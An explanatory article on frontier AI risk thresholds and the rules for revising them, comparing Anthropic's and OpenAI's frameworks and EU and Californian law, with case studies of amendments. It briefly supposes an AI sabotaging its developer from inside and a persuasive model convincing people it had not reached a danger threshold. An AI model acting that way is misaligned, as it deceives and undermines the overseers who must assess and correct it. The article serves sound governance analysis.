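# AI risk thresholds that fix the rules for revision instead of the values

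## What AI thresholds are and how they can be changed

An AI risk threshold is a stated level of capability, risk or training compute at which a developer or a regulator must act. These thresholds apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A developer may keep its ordinary precautions until a model reaches the threshold, and must then add stronger safeguards, such as better protection against theft of the model or limits on who may use it.

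Most thresholds are set out in a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy linking thresholds to safeguards. The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each published one of the first frameworks in late 2023, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both companies belong. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the research organisation that introduced the concept of these frameworks.

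Whoever sets a threshold must also decide how it can change. A company or legislature can fix the value and keep to it, or stay free to change it whenever it sees good reason. It can also leave the value open and fix only the revision rule, which sets out in advance when and in which direction the threshold may change, who must approve the change, and how much about it must be made public.

### Capability, risk and compute

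A capability threshold describes something a model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, contains one for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. Developers cannot measure this ability directly, so they run tests whose scores stand in for it, consult experts, and then make a judgment. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI acknowledges that some tests can help show that a model has not reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has. The company adds that it has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because it could not rule this out.

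A risk threshold sets how much risk is acceptable, based on both the likelihood and severity of harm. The clearest cases come from older industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation standard, under which the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

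AI has no threshold this exact. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found no clear limit of this kind at the frontier companies. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, but it gives no probability, so it specifies at most half of a risk threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that setting a threshold is difficult partly because AI developers have no history comparable to the records of past failures that aviation regulators can use.

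A compute threshold is based on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Under Article 51(2) of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> (a one followed by 25 zeros) floating-point operations to train counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider takes on extra duties. A company can measure this number easily and forecast it before training begins, but compute is only loosely related to danger. Better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less compute, and some very large models have only benign abilities.

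Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute thresholds as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, and capability thresholds as the main trigger for safeguards. They would use risk thresholds indirectly, to help decide where to set the capability thresholds, at least until risk estimates become more reliable.

### If capability X, then safeguard Y

A threshold has an effect only if crossing it has a consequence. Thresholds usually state that if a model has capability X, then safeguard Y is required. For Anthropic's weapons threshold, Y includes automated filters on what users ask and what the model answers, controls on which trusted users may bypass those filters, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security controls.

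OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two threshold levels, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches a High threshold needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches a Critical threshold also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the classification required stronger safeguards.

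After a model crosses a capability threshold and the developer adds safeguards, someone usually has to decide whether the model is safe enough to release or train further. The Frontier Model Forum treats this as a separate threshold for acceptable training or deployment. This second threshold is often vaguer than the capability threshold.

The consequence of crossing a capability threshold can also change while the threshold stays the same. In the first RSP, of September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. The current RSP pairs each threshold with measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do, and with more demanding measures that it recommends for the whole industry but does not commit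 to following alone.

Legislators also set thresholds, in two different ways. The EU wrote a number into its AI Act. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) instead requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and lets them choose the thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is closer to California's approach. The relevant measure, as reproduced by METR, requires signatories to define measurable tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so a developer whose model reaches the top tier has to write a new one.

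### Tightening and loosening

Tightening a threshold means changing it to require safeguards earlier or for more models, and loosening it means changing it to require them later or for fewer models.

Raising a compute threshold loosens the rule because it exempts models. Many readers misunderstand this because "raising the threshold" sounds like raising a standard. Suppose the EU raised its figure from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A model that took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, which the present figure covers, would fall below the line, and its provider would no longer owe the extra duties on the basis of compute. Lowering the figure to 10<sup>24</sup> would tighten the rule by bringing in more models.

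The same is true of the other kinds of threshold. Moving the aviation limit from one in a billion to one in a hundred million per flight-hour would allow ten times the risk. Changing a weapons threshold to require that a model help people with no technical background, rather than science graduates, would loosen it, because that takes a more capable model. Rewriting it to cover help for specialists with doctorates would tighten it.

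Real amendments are often harder to classify, because a threshold stated in words can't simply be raised or lowered like a number. The change log in the RSP has examples. In October 2024 Anthropic loosened its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy and sustain itself, by turning it into a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing but no longer brings in stronger safeguards automatically. The same revision tightened the policy by adding a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI research. The July 2026 revision is less clear-cut. One of the ways Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met is if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. Under the July text, a constant or slowing pace would not count, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. Readers who thought the earlier wording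 covered that case will see a loosening, while Anthropic presents the change as a better statement of what it meant to capture.

A threshold can also change in effect without being amended. Many thresholds measure how much a model adds to what people could already do, so the result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is whatever tools exist today, each new model can look like a small addition to the last, even when the total increase is large. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline prevents it. OpenAI, for example, measures help with known biological and chemical threats against the tools available in 2021. The Forum worries that fixed baselines could handicap a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

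### The four parts of a revision rule

A revision rule sets out when a review happens, which way the value may move, who approves the change, and what the developer publishes about it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both specified some of these in writing.

| | Anthropic, RSP | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| When | No fixed date for reviewing thresholds | At least once every 12 months |
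| Which way | Either | Either |
| Who approves | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The legal department oversees updates; material ones go to two board-level bodies "for oversight" |
| What the company publishes | The new version by its effective date, with a log of differences | A changelog with justifications, within 30 days of a material update |

Of the frameworks in force, OpenAI's comes closest to fixing the rules for revision without fixing the values. Its timetable and publication deadline are firm, but several of its thresholds are open to revision. OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory and open to substantial change, and it gives a similar warning about most of its tiers for loss of control over a model. The revision rule is weaker on who must approve a change. Updates are presented to a board committee for oversight, which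 is a weaker check than requiring the committee's consent, and the framework does not make clear whose refusal would stop a change.

Neither company restricts the direction in which a threshold may move. For its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public safety goals, Anthropic promises to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot meet it, but it has made no such promise for its capability thresholds.

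Publishing revisions is the most developed part of current practice. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public page that lists the versions of its policy and, for most of the recent ones, provides a marked-up comparison with the previous version. A companion page, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), preserves the wording of goals that the company has completed or meaningfully modified.

A rule can also tie changes in a threshold's value to a condition. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the limits could be readjusted as confidence in safety techniques grows and as human abilities develop. The proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would play,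 so it gives a reason to change the limits without establishing who may change them.

### Two objections

The rationalization objection is that whoever can revise a threshold will find reasons to loosen it when it is about to become a constraint. The reasons may be sincere, but a company with a finished model and a rival close behind is badly placed to judge whether its own limit was too strict.

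The obsolescence objection is that a threshold value fixed early will be wrong by the time it applies, because capabilities, tests and knowledge of threats change. An outdated value can burden harmless models or let dangerous ones through.

Fixing a threshold's value prevents developers from rationalizing a looser one, but the value will become outdated. If developers can revise it freely, it stays current, but the decision rests with those who have the most to gain from loosening it. Proponents of fixed revision rules hope that a procedure will become outdated more slowly than a number. Whether the procedure also constrains a developer under pressure depends on what it requires.

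### Frameworks and laws in force

These are the main documents that set thresholds, or require developers to set them, as of early December 2026.

| Document | Version and date |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Version 2, 15 April 2025 |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | 28 May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | Version 3.0, as METR listed it in December 2025 |
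| EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) | Duties for general-purpose models apply since 2 August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | In effect since 1 January 2026 |

METR's December 2025 list also includes Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Such lists go out of date quickly. This one includes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and the company has since issued five more versions.

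OpenAI's two documents overlap. The company wrote the newer one to meet the Californian and European rules, but OpenAI (2026) describes the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version of the framework was under way. OpenAI has already changed its practice, and *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes new requirements, including safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training.

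Anthropic may already have met its threshold for automated research. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company has activated part of its policy, and a separate account that the company's stock-market filing now describes the threshold as met.

New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, Mondaq reported in April 2026. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), sketched federal legislation that would require risk assessments and set speed limits on AI that improves itself. Such legislation is still only a proposal.

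## The case for fixing the values

Suppose a developer decides in January that if its next model can help amateurs make biological weapons, it will spend three months strengthening its safeguards before release. The promise requires little of the company at that point, because no such model exists, and customers and regulators think better of the company for making it. By September the company has finished the model, tests show that it crosses the threshold, and a rival plans to release something similar within weeks. The company has already benefited from the goodwill, and keeping the promise would now mean losing three months of sales. Even if the danger is exactly what the company estimated in January, moving the threshold now looks better to the company than keeping its promise.

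Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the classic account in 1977, writing about government policy. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best at the outset but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. If the company had learned over the summer that such models were less dangerous than it feared, it would have a good reason to change the threshold. In the example, only its own position has changed, and it has learned nothing new about the danger.

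The freedom to revise a threshold also does harm before the September deadline, because engineers who expect the company to move it have less reason to build the safeguards in the spring. The company then reaches the deadline unprepared, which makes moving the threshold even more tempting. If nobody can move the threshold, the company can release on time only if the safeguards are ready.

Proponents of fixed values therefore want a company to give up the choice early, while it has little to lose by doing so. They need not think its managers are dishonest, since sincere people face the same temptation. Even Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of these frameworks and opposes rigid commitments, accepts part of the case. He says his opponents worry that flexible policies leave room for motivated reasoning, and he calls that worry "fair as far as it goes".

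### Who asked for thresholds in advance

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) was an early call for developers to specify risk thresholds in advance. This list of suggested practices, released five days before that year's AI Safety Summit, also suggested that developers commit to particular safeguards at each threshold and prepare to pause if those safeguards were not in place. Each threshold should rest on observations specific enough that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had met it. A company would then have decided how to respond to a difficult situation before facing it, and outsiders could check whether it had kept its commitments. The document also suggested setting some thresholds deliberately low, so that safeguards would be running before a model reached the level that really worried the company.

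The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Anthropic presents its Responsible Scaling Policy as one way to meet them, and the Frontier Model Forum cites them when discussing how to define thresholds.

In its February 2025 brief, the Forum argued for deciding early because safeguards against biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks can take a lot of money and time to build. A company that waits until it has a dangerous model may start too late. The Forum, whose members are the developers themselves, also warned that without predefined thresholds, decisions about safety measures may become more ad hoc, a concern close to the rationalization objection.

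The UK officials wrote that developers might refine their thresholds periodically, given how uncertain future capabilities were, and the Forum also expected refinement, so neither wanted values that could never change. The case for fixed values rests on their reasons for deciding early and on the further point that an early decision gives little protection if the company can change it later.

Even when a threshold is fixed, someone must judge whether a model has crossed it. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the first of its two thresholds for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A company that cannot move a threshold may instead persuade itself that its model has not reached it. The specific observations that the UK officials wanted would leave less room for this, though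 they conceded that the science of testing was not advanced enough to detect every risk that way.

### Anthropic's security standard

Two revisions from the spring of 2025 are the most useful evidence on whether developers behave as the argument predicts. The first concerns AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the package of safeguards that Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons then required. ASL-3 consists of a deployment standard, which guards against misuse of the model, and a security standard, which guards against theft of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run it without Anthropic's filters.

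On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard. The old wording explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the thieves that the company had to protect against. The new wording excludes all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated" insiders. Under Anthropic's definition, insiders of any skill level count as sophisticated if they have persistent access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access.

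Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed under ASL-3. Anthropic had left the capability threshold unchanged but reduced what crossing it required, which can save a developer as much trouble as raising the threshold.

Anthropic justified the amendment by saying that protection against these insiders would do little to reduce the relevant dangers. The weapons threshold concerns large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets around the filters, than from theft, so it judged that the relatively few employees who might be able to steal the weights did not significantly affect the risk. ASL-3 security also applied to models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. For those models, Anthropic was mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging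 the company from inside. Anthropic calls the amendment "a minor revision" on its policy page.

Greenblatt (2025), chief scientist at Redwood Research, accused Anthropic in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute so you can meet requirements". He pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees could get the relevant access, and thought it might be a large share of the technical staff. He also doubted that a company could ignore these insiders and still keep out organised criminals, whom the standard still covered, because criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. He suspected that the security measures Anthropic had ready would have met the new standard but not the old one. If so, the company might have been breaching its own policy before it changed the text.

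He allowed for innocent explanations. Anthropic might, for example, have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too costly to keep up. Other facts also favour the company. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it began preparing ASL-3 when its latest model did not yet need it. It then applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before determining whether the model had reached the threshold. In the announcement, Anthropic also promised further work on "more sophisticated insider threats", which it had just removed from the standard.

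Karnofsky, who was then working on the policy at Anthropic, has since written that people disagreed about what the security standard was for. Some believed it meant stopping even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time the company had. Others thought the company was aiming lower. The old wording fits the stricter reading better, since it named only one narrow exception. If that reading was right, Anthropic was unlikely to meet the requirement and dropped it just before it would have applied.

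The dates alone don't show why Anthropic changed the standard so late. The rationalization objection predicts a late change, but a company acting in good faith might make one too, because people read a standard most carefully when they are about to certify that they meet it. To tell these apart, an outsider would need to know what Anthropic's security could withstand on 13 May and when the company started drafting the amendment. The changelog gives neither. The dates do show that by the time Anthropic first applied the standard, anyone relying on the version published in March had the wrong one. A proponent of fixed values would count that as a failure whatever the motive, and it happened under a policy that requires the board to approve every change and the company to publish it before it takes effect.

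### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

The second revision removed the thresholds for persuasion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. A model would reach the High level if its output could change minds as effectively as a "country-wide change agent", and the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI would release only models that scored Medium or below with safeguards in place, so a High score for persuasion could have delayed a release.

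On 15 April 2025 OpenAI dropped its persuasion category. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced five criteria for the risks OpenAI tracks. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (people could not already cause the harm with existing tools) and "instantaneous or irremediable". A harm meets the last criterion if people feel it immediately or if there is no feasible way to remedy it. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems called for a response from society as a whole. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

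In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found only one criterion that would explain the exclusion of persuasion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He thought persuasion could meet it, because people a model has persuaded may not want to undo the effect. A model at the old Critical level could presumably also convince the people talking to it that it was not at that level.

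Others suspected commercial motives. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, said one had to wonder whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said, more cautiously, that it would be a troubling trend if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems seemed to be approaching those risks.

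OpenAI's decision to remove persuasion can reasonably be defended. A safety researcher from outside the company, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, found the change reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. But OpenAI published the criteria and the removal together, so readers cannot tell whether the criteria led to the removal or the company chose criteria that would allow it. If OpenAI had adopted the criteria a year earlier, readers could have seen it apply a general rule to an awkward case.

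The timing is weaker evidence here than in Anthropic's case. As thezvi noted, the revision came right before OpenAI released its model o3. But OpenAI (2025) had already announced in February, in an update for the Paris AI summit, that it was revising the framework and would refine its risk thresholds, so the whole rewrite was not a last-minute change to suit o3. The February update still listed persuasion as a covered risk, though, and gave no sign that the category would be removed. To show that persuasion was about to delay a model, critics would need test scores close to the High level. Without them, the removal shows that OpenAI could abolish a threshold on its own authority, but not that it did so to keep the threshold from delaying a model.

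Commentators also saw improvements in the revision. thezvi judged that OpenAI had strengthened its biological and chemical thresholds. Another commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company, but found the safeguards too loosely specified to be much of a commitment. A rule that froze the 2023 text would have kept persuasion but also blocked these improvements. Persuasion has also partly returned, since OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation.

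### A target that worked

These two cases show developers changing their safeguards and thresholds under commercial pressure, but they do not show that fixed safeguards and thresholds would have made anyone safer. The best evidence that fixed targets improve safety comes from Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the RSP as version 3.0 because he thought its commitments were too rigid. He believes that without something very much like the RSP, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks as they are for the particular uses that worry it most.

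The deployment half of ASL-3 required Anthropic to show that its safeguards could withstand persistent attempts at misuse. The main defence is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that filter out dangerous material about weapons. Karnofsky says that researchers prioritised it largely because the policy put pressure on them to meet the ASL-3 target.

In Karnofsky's account, the policy mattered even more for getting the rest of the company to cooperate than for inventing the classifiers. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners offering the models on their own platforms ran the same checks. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. Because the company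 had publicly declared the goal, anyone whose decision threatened it could expect resistance from colleagues and perhaps a conversation with senior management. Karnofsky doubts that the work would have succeeded if each team had been free to decide how much priority to give it.

The public report on these safeguards had a similar effect. Karnofsky writes that when someone proposed weakening a filter or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

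This is one insider's judgment of what his company would otherwise have done, and there is no comparable company without the policy to check it against. Karnofsky has reason to think well of a project he worked on, but he opposes rigid commitments, so he has little reason to exaggerate what this one achieved. He is unsure that the result justified all the effort. His view of the security half of ASL-3 is more mixed. It led Anthropic to invest more in security, but he worries that the focus on protecting model weights drew attention away from more ordinary weaknesses.

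The contrast between the two halves of ASL-3 still supports the case for fixed values. Anthropic's changelog records no change to the deployment standard between October 2024 and the release of Claude Opus 4, and Karnofsky credits that standard with a clear success. The company narrowed the security standard eight days before it applied. But Anthropic also turned out to be able to meet the deployment target, which may explain both why the company left it alone and why it worked.

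Anthropic could have amended the deployment target at any time. Karnofsky thinks the policy was effective mostly because everyone in the company knew that its goals were public and that the leadership supported them. His account supports keeping a target in place long enough for people to organise their work around it. It gives less support to a value that nobody may change, because the staff who built these safeguards never worked under one.

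## The case for revising freely on the merits

Karnofsky credits the ASL-3 target with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak, yet he spent a year pushing to replace the policy that contained it. Anthropic published the replacement, version 3.0 of the RSP, on 24 February 2026, and he published a long defence of it the same day. He argues that companies should be able to change these policies when doing so would improve them, and that outsiders should judge each change on its merits, without presuming that loosening is wrong.

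Karnofsky's argument starts from how little anyone knows when writing a commitment. A binding commitment makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if the company foresaw its situation correctly, but harder to do the right thing if it did not. The less confident a company is in its forecast, the weaker the case for binding itself. He now thinks good commitments are harder to write than he believed in 2023, when he worked with METR on the first proposals.

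Anthropic's first year under the policy provides some small examples. The original RSP required a round of tests every three months. Anthropic finished one round three days late, which gave staff time to improve the tests, and then had to report the delay as a failure to follow the policy. It also replaced the placeholder autonomy tests named in the policy with tests it considered better, although on one reading it should have amended the policy first. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months and gave itself more freedom over testing methods. However, these rules covered how to test a model, not how dangerous a model had to be before safeguards were required.

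Keeping a mistaken commitment also does harm. Much of the work of meeting it falls to the people who care most about safety, which takes them away from problems they consider more urgent. If they think a requirement is unreasonable, they may satisfy its wording but neglect its purpose, and their colleagues may come to resent safety work in general. Karnofsky would therefore look for the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain".

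Karnofsky's main example is ASL-4 and ASL-5, the safeguard packages after ASL-3 in the old policy. Anthropic had left them largely undefined, but people generally took them to include protecting model weights against state-backed attackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cites the research institute RAND, which describes its own highest security standard as "currently not possible". ASL-3 had given staff a target they could reach with effort, but for the later levels they could either gamble on long shots or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon.

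### Pressure to find that a model is below the threshold

Under the old policy, if Anthropic found a model had crossed one of these higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop unilaterally. Karnofsky thought this could greatly damage the company while doing little to benefit the public. He describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards were on course to be strong enough. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he felt the pressure and wanted to remove it.

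An immovable threshold can push a company to build safeguards only if the company is able to build them, which is a problem for the case for fixed values. If it can't build them, its easiest way to keep working is to find that its model has not crossed the threshold.

Karnofsky expects a company to be more candid about a finding when the consequences for the company are milder. Reports that Anthropic now describes its automated-research threshold as met would fit that prediction, because reaching the threshold no longer automatically requires a pause. But they are weak evidence, because the model may have been so far past the threshold that the company would have said so under any policy. Milder consequences also mean a weaker response when a model really is dangerous.

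### The grey zone

A developer may become unable to show that a model is safe long before anyone can show that it is dangerous. Karnofsky calls the period in between the "grey zone". His example is Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to apply ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. The company felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

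Karnofsky doesn't name the trial and describes its results as forthcoming. It is probably the one that Anthropic links to in its announcement of version 3.0, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. A random half had only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety classifiers switched off.

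Four of the 77 people with access to the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The models gave no detectable help on that measure, but the group with access had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues later pooled the data and estimated that the models made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have hindered novices or more than doubled their chances.

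The trial couldn't settle the question because so few people finished. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. Given the rate they saw without the models, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results were also out of date when the paper came out in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had both released newer models during the trial, and Anthropic had by then reached Claude Opus 4.6. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, and conclude that biosecurity policy has to adapt as new evidence arrives.

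The grey zone undermines one of the original hopes for thresholds. Anthropic had expected that when a model reached an important threshold, the company could use its evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act. But Anthropic was itself uncertain, so its case was weak. A company that pauses in the grey zone takes on all the disadvantages of pausing without having much evidence to show anyone else. Karnofsky expects that in the present political climate, others would dismiss the company as alarmist and use the time to catch up.

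This is a good argument against a threshold that triggers a pause, but a weaker argument against one that triggers precautions a company can manage. When Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, it said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold. A fixed threshold with a rule of caution handled the uncertainty quite well in that case because the safeguards were ready.

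### Tests that models have outrun

Anthropic has an interest in saying that its old policy was unworkable, so evidence from outside the company is useful. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, which gave it tighter estimates for the most capable models (METR, 2026).

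Little more than three months after the expansion, METR's tasks were again too short to measure the strongest models properly. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its published results, along with a notice in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

Tests for biological weapons have a similar problem. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily. Slower ones, such as the laboratory trial, take so long that more powerful models are available before the studies finish.

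These figures support the obsolescence objection, but mainly for tests. A threshold that describes a dangerous ability in words, as Anthropic's weapons threshold does, can remain a sensible place to require safeguards even after every existing test has become too easy. A company could therefore fix the threshold and remain free to replace the tests. This would not work for a compute threshold, which is itself a number that can go out of date.

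### What version 3.0 replaced

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Readers took this to mean the company would pause if necessary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that commitment and reorganised most of the surrounding policy.

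| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | An implied pause, with an exception if competitors lacked similar safeguards | A commitment to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Safeguards for more capable models | Further ASL packages, largely undefined | Company plans, plus stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
| Goals for safety work | Whatever the next ASL required | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public, non-binding goals |
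| Reporting on risk | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months |

Under the industry-wide recommendations, developers should make a "strong argument" that their models will not cause a catastrophe, and the argument has to meet a higher standard as models become more capable. For the most dangerous capabilities, meeting that standard would probably require protecting model weights to roughly RAND's second-highest security level.

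Anthropic doesn't promise to follow these recommendations if other developers don't, but it does commit to delaying development and deployment in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will have one very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must delay until it can make the strong argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the strong argument, and Anthropic must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If even one careless competitor is close behind, neither commitment applies. Anthropic thinks that situation is likely and changed the policy for that reason. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. In April 2026 Anthropic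 clarified that it can still pause when the policy doesn't require it.

The Roadmap is meant to keep the pressure of a public target without the threat of a pause. Karnofsky's team asked the people who would do the work whether each goal was achievable, and looked for circumstances in which they might regret setting it. One of the first goals was to find weaknesses in the safeguards more effectively than the hundreds of outsiders in the company's bug bounty programme. Karnofsky thinks the embarrassment of missing a public goal will still motivate people, but says it is an open question whether the Roadmap will be as powerful as the old commitments.

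A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal models that pose significant additional risks. It must give evidence of what the models can do and how well the safeguards work, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

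The rewrite therefore rests on two arguments. The first is that Anthropic learned its commitments were badly designed, which Karnofsky says was his main reason. The second, emphasised in the policy itself, is that the world would not be safer if Anthropic alone kept them. This second argument would apply even to a threshold that was up to date. A critic can accept that thresholds become obsolete and still think Anthropic should have kept its promise to pause.

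### GovAI's assessment

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's assessment, reacted rather negatively at first because they thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, deploying without adequate safeguards would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators' attention. A pause would also have been a credible warning to others. They doubt that people will react as strongly to a Risk Report that finds the risk unacceptably high and then defends deployment.

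Williams and Freund became more positive about the policy after studying it closely. They had already thought that Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and the old exception for competitors meant that the company had never unconditionally promised to. If Anthropic had kept the commitment to pause and used the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little to the overall risk, even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund thought it better to drop the commitment openly and introduce other measures. They particularly valued the Risk Reports for covering internal models and explaining decisions to proceed, which no other frontier company did in a structured way.

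They still worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more without much added burden, such as minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability.

Their most serious reservation is that the new documents still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from the public reports. Version 3.0 requires outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. Anthropic has since given the Trust the power to request a review and approve the reviewers, which partly addresses this concern.

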